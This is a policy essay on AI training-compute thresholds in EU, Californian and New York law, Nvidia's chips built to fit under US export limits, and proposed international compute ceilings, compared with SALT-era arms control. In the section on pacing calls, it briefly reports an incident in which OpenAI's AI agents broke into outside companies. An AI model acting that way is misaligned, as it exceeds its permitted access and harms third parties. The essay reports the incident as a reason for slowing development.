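| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, plus a revenue test for the fullest duties | Published safety protocols and other disclosures | Takes effect January 2027 |

The EU also has a lower threshold, at which a model begins to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) puts it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must adopt a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on the models.

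### Why a trigger pulls downward

All of these numbers are trigger thresholds. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP in Europe or 10^26 in California takes on tests, paperwork and possible penalties, but may still train one with ten times as much compute. Ford's argument for keeping up to the Vladivostok ceiling depended on parity with the Soviet Union. The AI laws give developers no allowance, so one that stops at 10^24 FLOP does not fall behind what a rival is legally entitled to.

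If the thresholds influence developers, they would probably encourage them to stay just under the limit. A company planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could cut it by a sixth, lose little capability and avoid the extra duties the EU imposes above 10^25. A company planning a run of 10^27 would have to cut it by 99 per cent. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling roughly every six months. On that trend, halving a planned run would set a developer back about six months, and a developer that stayed under a fixed threshold would fall further behind every year. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies a little behind the leaders.

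Developers' incentive to avoid a threshold also depends on how heavy the duties above it are. Heim and Koessler recommend that a crude measure such as compute should trigger only light, provisional requirements, with closer tests of the model used to determine any further duties. This would give developers less reason to avoid the threshold. Banning models above the same threshold, as some researchers propose, would give them much more.

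### Looking for models just under the line

If developers were avoiding the 10^25 FLOP threshold, models might cluster just below it with a gap above, or there might be evidence that a developer shrank a planned run after legislators chose the number. No published data or study appears to show either. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a law paper, discusses avoidance as a possibility and proposes remedies, but does not claim that developers had already done it.

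The limited evidence available shows developers going past the threshold rather than stopping at it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reports that the research institute Epoch AI estimated that several flagship models had already crossed 10^25 FLOP by February 2025. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, almost four times the threshold. Meta released that model with open weights, so it probably did not expect to escape notice.

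This is weaker evidence of indifference to the threshold than it looks. Meta released the model in July 2024, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that trained their flagship models in 2023 and 2024 did so before the threshold imposed any duties on them.

A model trained below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is also weak evidence, by itself, that its developer was avoiding regulation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its December 2024 model, V3, with less than 10^25 FLOP, by outside estimates. Its efficient methods and limited access to the best chips explain that figure without any intent to avoid European requirements. To show avoidance, a researcher would need to know what the company had planned.

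Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so outside estimates are often too rough to distinguish a model at 9 × 10^24 from one at 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission may have better data. The AI Act requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have done so yet. On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, including one set about safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients of that set, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

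Regulators have tried to close the obvious ways around compute thresholds. California also counts computing used for material modifications after the original training run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. When the EU decides whether a distilled or compressed model is general-purpose, it also counts the compute used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Otherwise a company could train a very large model, never release it, and sell a smaller copy that appeared to have taken almost no computing.

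### Chips built to a number

Export controls on AI chips provide much clearer evidence that companies design to a limit. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a limit on computing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on interconnect, the rate at which chips exchange data. Interconnect matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

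Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits, so the company made versions for China, the A800 and H800. These could do the main AI calculations as fast as the originals but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, which was slow enough to put them outside the controls. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, describes the two chips as products that Nvidia developed to comply with the rules.

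A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips under its limits were still too useful, writing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that BIS dropped the interconnect limit, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China to stay under.

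The new rule measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 and so exceeded 4,800, which means that removing the interconnect condition would have covered it even without the density test.

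BIS also added a second, lower set of thresholds, because one company had designed to its first limit and the agency wanted to know about any chips that followed. Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2, could go to China only after the exporter had notified the government and waited out a 25-day review. A Bureau of Industry and Security summary describes these chips as having performance "just below the restricted threshold".

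Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and a density of about 2.9, too low to meet the other test. Because the rules no longer counted interconnect speed, Nvidia raised it back to the H100's rate.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes a second) | Limit it was designed to stay under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | None |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Interconnect of 600 |
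| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | None |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Interconnect of 600 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | TPP of 2,400 |

In each round, Nvidia reduced the quantity the rule measured by about as much as it had to and kept what the rule did not measure. In April 2025 the US government also required licences for the H20, and it has changed its policy on sales to China several times since.

The United States alone imposed these limits, on its own exporters and on others using American technology. China had not agreed to them and received no allowance, so nobody could argue that it was entitled to chips with a TPP of 2,400. The versions Nvidia made for China also don't show that a ceiling led anyone to build more. Nvidia already sold faster chips elsewhere and had to degrade them for China, which is what an effective cap should cause. The case shows how precisely a company will design to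 a number when exceeding it means losing a large market. The nearest parallel is the "treaty cruisers" of the 1920s, though the naval powers had agreed to those limits themselves.

The difference in penalties probably explains why the chip limits produced such obvious clustering and the training thresholds have not. Formally, both only trigger requirements, and a chip above the limit needs a licence. But BIS reviews licence applications for China with a presumption of denial, so the chip limit came close to being a ceiling. A developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP can still sell its model to its customers. Chips are also easier to study, because a manufacturer cannot sell one without disclosing its specifications.

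BIS told companies that had asked for more notice that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire equipment and stockpile parts. The rush of American nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit began in 1976 supports that concern. The AI Act, by contrast, gave developers who released a model before August 2025 up to two extra years to comply. Competition also gave companies reason to release models quickly, so a flurry of launches that summer would not show that the law had hurried them.

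### What the count misses

The most basic objection to regulating by training compute is that it measures an input, while regulators care about harm. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is linked to harm through three inexact relationships. More compute tends to reduce a model's "loss", its error on the training task. Lower loss tends to come with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to come with greater risk. The last relationship also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

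Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged what the thresholds were for. In their view, regulators should use compute only to choose which models to examine, and should use tests of those models to decide what developers must do. This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because their developers would only have to undergo a review. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which would not be flagged for review.

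The California and New York definitions cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with less falls outside them, however capable it is. The EU partly avoids this problem because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute.

Such misses become more likely over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute. Digital Magazin points out that an efficient model could have more dangerous abilities than a wasteful one just over the threshold. Heim and Koessler regard the falling compute requirement as gradual progress across the field rather than evasion, because at any given moment a company that cuts its compute still gets a weaker model. They are probably right that this isn't evasion, but a regulator worried about a particular ability, such as finding software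 vulnerabilities, has the same problem whatever the developer's motives.

Thresholds are harder to apply to improvements made after the main training run. According to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, techniques such as fine-tuning can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. Counting the fine-tuning compute barely changes the total, because it was usually only about 1 per cent of the main run's compute, and at most about 14 per cent among the large models they knew of. Heim and Koessler therefore advised regulators to count only the main run and test the improved model directly.

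That advice dates from 2024, before developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. California's broader count will work better if such training makes up a large share of the total, but that total is harder to know in advance, since a developer may continue training a model in stages after release.

The newest objection is that developers can replace some training compute with inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers a question. Reasoning models can often solve harder problems if they work on them for longer, so a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could match a larger one when a user is willing to pay for more computing. The amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute varies by task, which makes it hard to build into a legal formula.

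A second threshold for inference compute would not give regulators the advance warning that made training compute attractive, because the amount depends on how many people use a model and for what, which nobody knows before release. It would be more practical to keep the training threshold as an early filter and test models with as much inference compute as a serious user could afford. These tests would show what a model can do with more compute, but only if the model crosses the training threshold or the regulator has another reason to test it.

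These objections mostly support lower thresholds, but there are also reasons to raise them. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP turn out to be fairly safe, or become cheap enough for hundreds of small companies to make, a fixed threshold would overwhelm regulators with notifications. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs use 64 times as much compute after three years, so a threshold that once covered only the leading developers will soon cover many others. A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced developers should therefore raise the threshold, while one worried about a fixed level of danger should lower it as methods improve. The AI Act allows either change, since it directs the Commission to adjust the threshold to "reflect the state of the art" and mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

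The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without a new EU law. Beginning in 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on redefining the scope of SB 53. These thresholds should be easier to change than the Vladivostok ceilings, because no rival has to agree.

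## Proposed ceilings on AI compute, and whether they would anchor expansion

Compute thresholds in European and American law trigger duties for developers but do not limit how much compute they may use. Some researchers and campaigners propose ceilings that no developer may exceed, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Whether such a ceiling would restrain developers or become a target depends largely on where in that range it falls.

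### The proposed numbers

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, perhaps for decades. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of older models would have a limit of 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already released the weights of many large models and cannot recall them.

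Controls on chips would help enforce these limits. Within 120 days, owners would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Reaching 10^24 would take them about two years, so breaking the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be slow.

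Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, set his limit a thousand times higher. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he proposed caps of 10^27 FLOP on training a model and 10^20 operations a second on running one, which is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Developers would register any training run above 10^25 FLOP. His count of training compute includes data preparation, fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, the training of the larger model it learned from.

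One campaigner, Andrea Miotti, has co-written proposals at both extremes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a moratorium starting at 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, published by April 2025, prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP and requires licences from 10^25. The limit rose from a tenth of the European Union's threshold to a hundred times that threshold, but the two plans work differently, so the increase does not show that Miotti was simply raising the limit to keep pace with the industry.

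*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, including those by Aguirre, by Scher and colleagues, and the 2025 plan by Miotti. A fourth sets a ceiling of 10^25, and the other four give no number because they are about how to check compliance. A 2025 review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than legislation does. The two ceilings of 10^27 are exceptions, although both plans would regulate developers from 10^25.

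### Calls to pace AI in 2026

In 2026 people inside the leading companies began to ask for a slower pace, but none of the main appeals included a ceiling. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement contained no number, and its central request was for "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open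 Letter*.

In a September letter, the legislators behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the companies to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable systems. This condition depends on safety progress and does not specify a level of compute.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, its three steps were outside evaluators working within the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these is a numeric limit. Later that month, according to Reuters, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, neither of which limits compute.

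The only actual ceilings proposed are in the drafts of 2023 to 2025. The people with the most influence over AI development have been arguing about its speed, which suggests that any limit they negotiated might be a limit on growth.

### Where the ceilings stand against current training runs

A ceiling can be set below the current level, at it, between the current and planned levels, or above what anyone plans to build. Classifying the AI proposals this way requires an estimate of the size of the largest current training run, which companies mostly keep secret.

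The firmest public estimates of training compute are old. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. Meta's Llama 3 405B, from July 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25. If the largest training runs have grown four- or fivefold a year since then, they would have reached 8 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 by October 2026. That range may be too high if growth has slowed, or too low because Llama was probably not the largest model of its day.

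Chip counts give a rough check on estimates of training compute. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at half its theoretical speed for 100 days, performs about 4 × 10^26 operations, so a company with two or three times as many chips could reach 10^27. Much higher estimates look implausible. The research group Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assumed 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6 by extrapolating from the jumps between OpenAI's earlier models, but a million H100s would have to run continuously for more than three years to do that many operations.

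A figure of 10^27 is therefore reasonable for the largest runs in late 2026, though it could be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction.

| Ceiling on one training run | Proposed by | Compared with a largest run of 10^27 | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil in 2023; Scher and colleagues in 2025 | One thousandth | Far below the current level |
| 10^25 FLOP | One of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | One hundredth | Far below the current level |
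| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre in 2025; Miotti and colleagues in 2025 | About equal | Near the current level |

The uncertainty matters only for the highest ceiling. A limit of 10^24 is below the current level by any plausible estimate, while a limit of 10^27 might either require the leading company to cut back or leave it room to triple its largest run.

An AI ceiling that looks generous when negotiators agree on it can bind before legislatures have ratified it. On the growth rates used above, the largest training run in April 2025 took about 10^26 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^27 would have been roughly ten times the level at the time. Developers had probably reached 10^27 within eighteen months. By contrast, the American force was still below the Vladivostok limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles twelve years after it was agreed.

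### What a flat ceiling leaves free

If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow by a factor of M in log M / log 5 years. A ceiling at twice the present level would then bind after about five months, and one at ten times the present level after about 17 months.

After that, capability keeps rising even though compute stays flat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued under a flat ceiling, a training run three years from now would produce a model as capable as one from a run 27 times larger today. "Effective compute" is compute multiplied by this gain in algorithmic efficiency. The table shows it under several kinds of limit, with today's largest run set to 1.

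| Limit | Largest run after three years | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 3,375 |
| Ten times today's level | 10 | 270 |
| Growth of at most twofold a year | 8 | 216 |
| Twice today's level | 2 | 54 |
| Today's level | 1 | 27 |
| Today's level, falling threefold a year | 0.04 | 1 |
| A thousandth of today's level | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Even a ceiling at ten times today's level would leave effective compute more than twelve times lower after three years than it would be without a limit. As in the 1974 debate over the Vladivostok ceilings, critics could measure from today and say that the treaty permits a 270-fold increase in effective compute, while defenders could measure from the trend and say that it prevents more than nine-tenths of the expected growth.

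The gain in efficiency resembles the growth in warheads per missile when launchers were capped but warheads were not. The average Soviet land-based missile carried about one warhead in 1974 and between four and five in 1986. Efficiency that triples every year would match that increase in under eighteen months.

AI differs from missiles in two ways, and both make the problem harder. First, payload limited the number of warheads a missile could carry, and SALT II froze the number on each existing type, but Forethought estimates that better software alone could raise effective compute by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 25 years at threefold a year. Second, adding warheads to a missile took a deliberate programme with visible flight tests. Better training methods come out of ordinary research, so a developer that fully obeyed the ceiling would still produce more capable models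 every year.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the needed operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They therefore want to limit research as well as compute. Their treaty body would list approved training techniques, and monitored runs could use only those. This is the nearest thing in AI to the SALT II freeze on warheads, but inspectors would enforce it by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers rather than by watching missile tests. Scher and colleagues think this enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

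The 27-fold figure holds only if a ceiling would not affect the rate of algorithmic progress. A ceiling might slow progress, since researchers need large experiments to test some ideas, or speed it up by shifting money and talent into the one kind of improvement still allowed. DeepSeek developed its efficient methods while short of the best chips, which is some evidence that a ceiling could speed progress up.

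### Arguments from SALT to AI

Writers who compare AI with nuclear arms control have mostly asked whether an agreement is possible and whether anyone could verify it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports disagreement over whether the analogy helps, with some people considering it a distraction from what is new about AI. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, draws lessons from negotiators' egos, the effects of technological change and the uses of talking.

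Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and treats SALT, the treaties that followed it and the chemical weapons ban as parts of one inspection system. SALT fits poorly in that system because it had no inspectors and each side relied on its own satellites. This is a reason to expect that an AI limit, like SALT, would count whatever outsiders can see.

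Scher and colleagues, who propose a ceiling on AI compute, cite the Washington naval treaty and START I as precedents for limits below existing levels, and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for capping something because larger versions are more dangerous. They mention SALT only as a precedent for protecting satellite surveillance.

Nobody seems to have applied the Vladivostok critics' complaint to AI and asked whether a generous compute ceiling would become a goal. The arguments below, on both sides, are therefore inferred from the arms control record and from what is known about AI companies.

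### The case that a generous ceiling would pull compute up

The parity argument is that an equal ceiling could encourage developers who are behind to expand up to it. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2024. If the largest Chinese runs have grown as fast as the industry since then, a ceiling of 10^27 would still be about twenty times their size, while the leading American companies would be at or near it. Chinese ministries could then cite the ceiling when they asked for chips, power stations and money, and anything less would look like accepting inferiority. Ford's advisers reasoned the same way in December 1974, when the United States was the side with room to grow.

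American officials might also use a ceiling to justify expansion. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. Senators who share this view might demand something in return for an equal limit, as Nunn and others did in 1979. The obvious demand would be more spending on military AI.

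Investors could treat a ceiling as information about the competition. A company raising money for a larger data centre could tell them that an international agreement had declared models trained with up to 10^27 FLOP acceptable, and that its rivals would train models that large. It would no longer have to argue that a bigger model was safe or sensible, because governments would have settled that.

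The AI proposals would probably cause training runs to bunch just below the ceiling, because they limit the size of each run but not the number of runs. SALT limited each country's whole force, so the closer precedent is the naval treaty of 1922, which limited the size of cruisers but not their number. It produced the "treaty cruisers", built up to the limit. Nvidia's chips for China show that the AI industry can also design precisely to a limit. A ceiling of 10^27 would probably become the standard size for a serious model, even for companies and governments that had been content with something smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would also cap chip production. Such a cap would be closer to SALT's limits, because it would create national totals to compare.

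The delay before a ceiling takes effect could do the most immediate harm. By Scoville's figures, the United States raised its rate of large nuclear tests from one a year to nine in the months before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. An AI ceiling announced in advance would give companies a similar reason to hurry. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers could keep running models trained before the agreement, whatever their size, so a company that expected the ban would want to finish its largest possible training run before it began.

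### The case that it would not

A ceiling can raise a developer's compute only if the developer would otherwise have used less. The largest training runs have grown four- or fivefold a year without a ceiling to aim at, limited mainly by chips, power and money. The conditions that helped turn naval limits into building goals in the 1930s, a ready programme and people willing to pay for it, are unusually strong in AI, but they also mean that the companies would reach the permitted level anyway. At fivefold annual growth, a ceiling set at ten times today's level would start to constrain the leading developers in about 17 months.

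The strength of this reply depends on whether companies would slow down without an agreement. That became a practical question in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into outside companies had forced it to pause its own model training. He later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. If leading developers were ready to hold at today's level for years, a ceiling ten times higher could make it respectable to resume expansion.

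Companies seem unlikely to hold back for long on their own. The signatories of the July letter asked for government help because competitive pressure is intense, and a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A generous ceiling would probably restrain the leaders a little later than a strict one, and it might encourage some of the followers to expand. The effect on followers is the more serious worry, since it would increase the number of places able to train powerful models.

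A high ceiling could also be worth having as a base for later cuts, which is how Kissinger defended the Vladivostok numbers. The argument is better for AI than it was for missiles, because every year without an agreement adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that a country could track new chips from the factory, since very few firms make them. In their view, finding hidden chips would mainly be a problem when the agreement started.

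Dodge and Hochberg also reject this. They argue that Moscow had a very poor record of compliance and that Beijing would cheat while American companies obeyed. The article adds, in a section they say was largely written by Claude, an AI model, that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". The SALT record supports them only in part. Washington said the Soviet Union broke or stretched several provisions, but the Soviet total of launchers, which satellites could count, stayed close to its 1979 level. Their own remedy, denying China advanced chips, also depends on knowing where chips go, and their examples of smuggling and of Chinese access through cloud services weaken the case for export controls as much as the case for a treaty.

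### Keeping a ceiling from becoming a goal

A limit below current levels removes the anchoring problem most directly, since nobody can build up to a number they have already passed. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP would force every frontier developer to stop its main line of work, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. The limit would also disadvantage latecomers, who could not train models equal to the larger ones that other countries could keep using. Washington would face a proposal that required the largest cuts from its own side, as Moscow did in March 1977.

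Low ceilings are also harder to check. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach each ceiling at the theoretical speed of its chips. Real runs would take perhaps twice as long.

| Hidden cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years | Very low; it fits in a shipping container |
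| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years | Low; its cooling looks like that of a hotel or hospital |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months | High; concealment is difficult |

The judgements in the last column come from Koopmanschap and Barten. They add that one analysis of satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. A ceiling of 10^27 is therefore fairly safe against hidden clusters of up to 10,000 chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips, however, could break a ceiling of 10^24 in under two weeks, so the stricter draft needs to account for every cluster above 16 chips.

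A falling schedule would start higher and so constrain the leaders less at first. To cancel out a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a ceiling of 10^27 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^25 after three years and about 1.4 × 10^24 after six, when the table's detection problem would apply in full. Governments may also agree to later reductions and never make them, as the Soviet Union did with the one reduction that SALT II scheduled. Building the reductions in from the start would help, because a government would have to break the agreement openly to avoid one, but that would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

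Limiting growth fits the language of the 2026 debate and would not require anyone to give up an existing model. For example, a company could double the size of its training run each year. But negotiators would need a verified starting figure for every developer, so anyone who trained an oversized model just before the count would gain an advantage. Equal growth rates would also preserve the existing ranking. A Chinese developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute would still have a twentieth ten years later, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. A common growth limit that let followers catch up would restore the room for expansion that the limit was supposed to remove. The permitted rate could also become the expected rate, much as NATO's 3 per cent goal became the starting point for bargaining over Carter's defence budget.

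Adjusting the ceiling for efficiency would deal with the uncounted gains, but they are hard to measure because efficiency differs from task to task and companies keep their best methods secret. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could show that larger models were safe. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could keep an outdated ceiling in place. Letting the agency make the final decision would solve this, but both governments would have to let outsiders set the size of their largest AI projects.

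The simplest remedy is a clause stating that the limit is a maximum, that it creates no right or expectation of reaching it, and that a party below it is in full standing. Few governments would object to such a clause, and it would deprive officials of one argument for building up to the limit. It would not have stopped Ford, because his obligation to keep up to the ceiling was political and did not come from the accord's text. In October 1974 Brezhnev had wanted a stronger commitment, an American promise not to use the right to 2,400. A modern equivalent would be for each side to declare its planned training runs alongside the ceiling, so that a side that later raised its plans would have to explain why.

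The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by making each large run below the ceiling subject to approval. A developer that wanted to train at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit of 10^24, would still need inspectors from both countries to agree. This would do the most to stop a limit from working as permission, but it would also be the hardest provision to negotiate, because each government could veto the other's training runs and its inspectors could read the code and data behind them.
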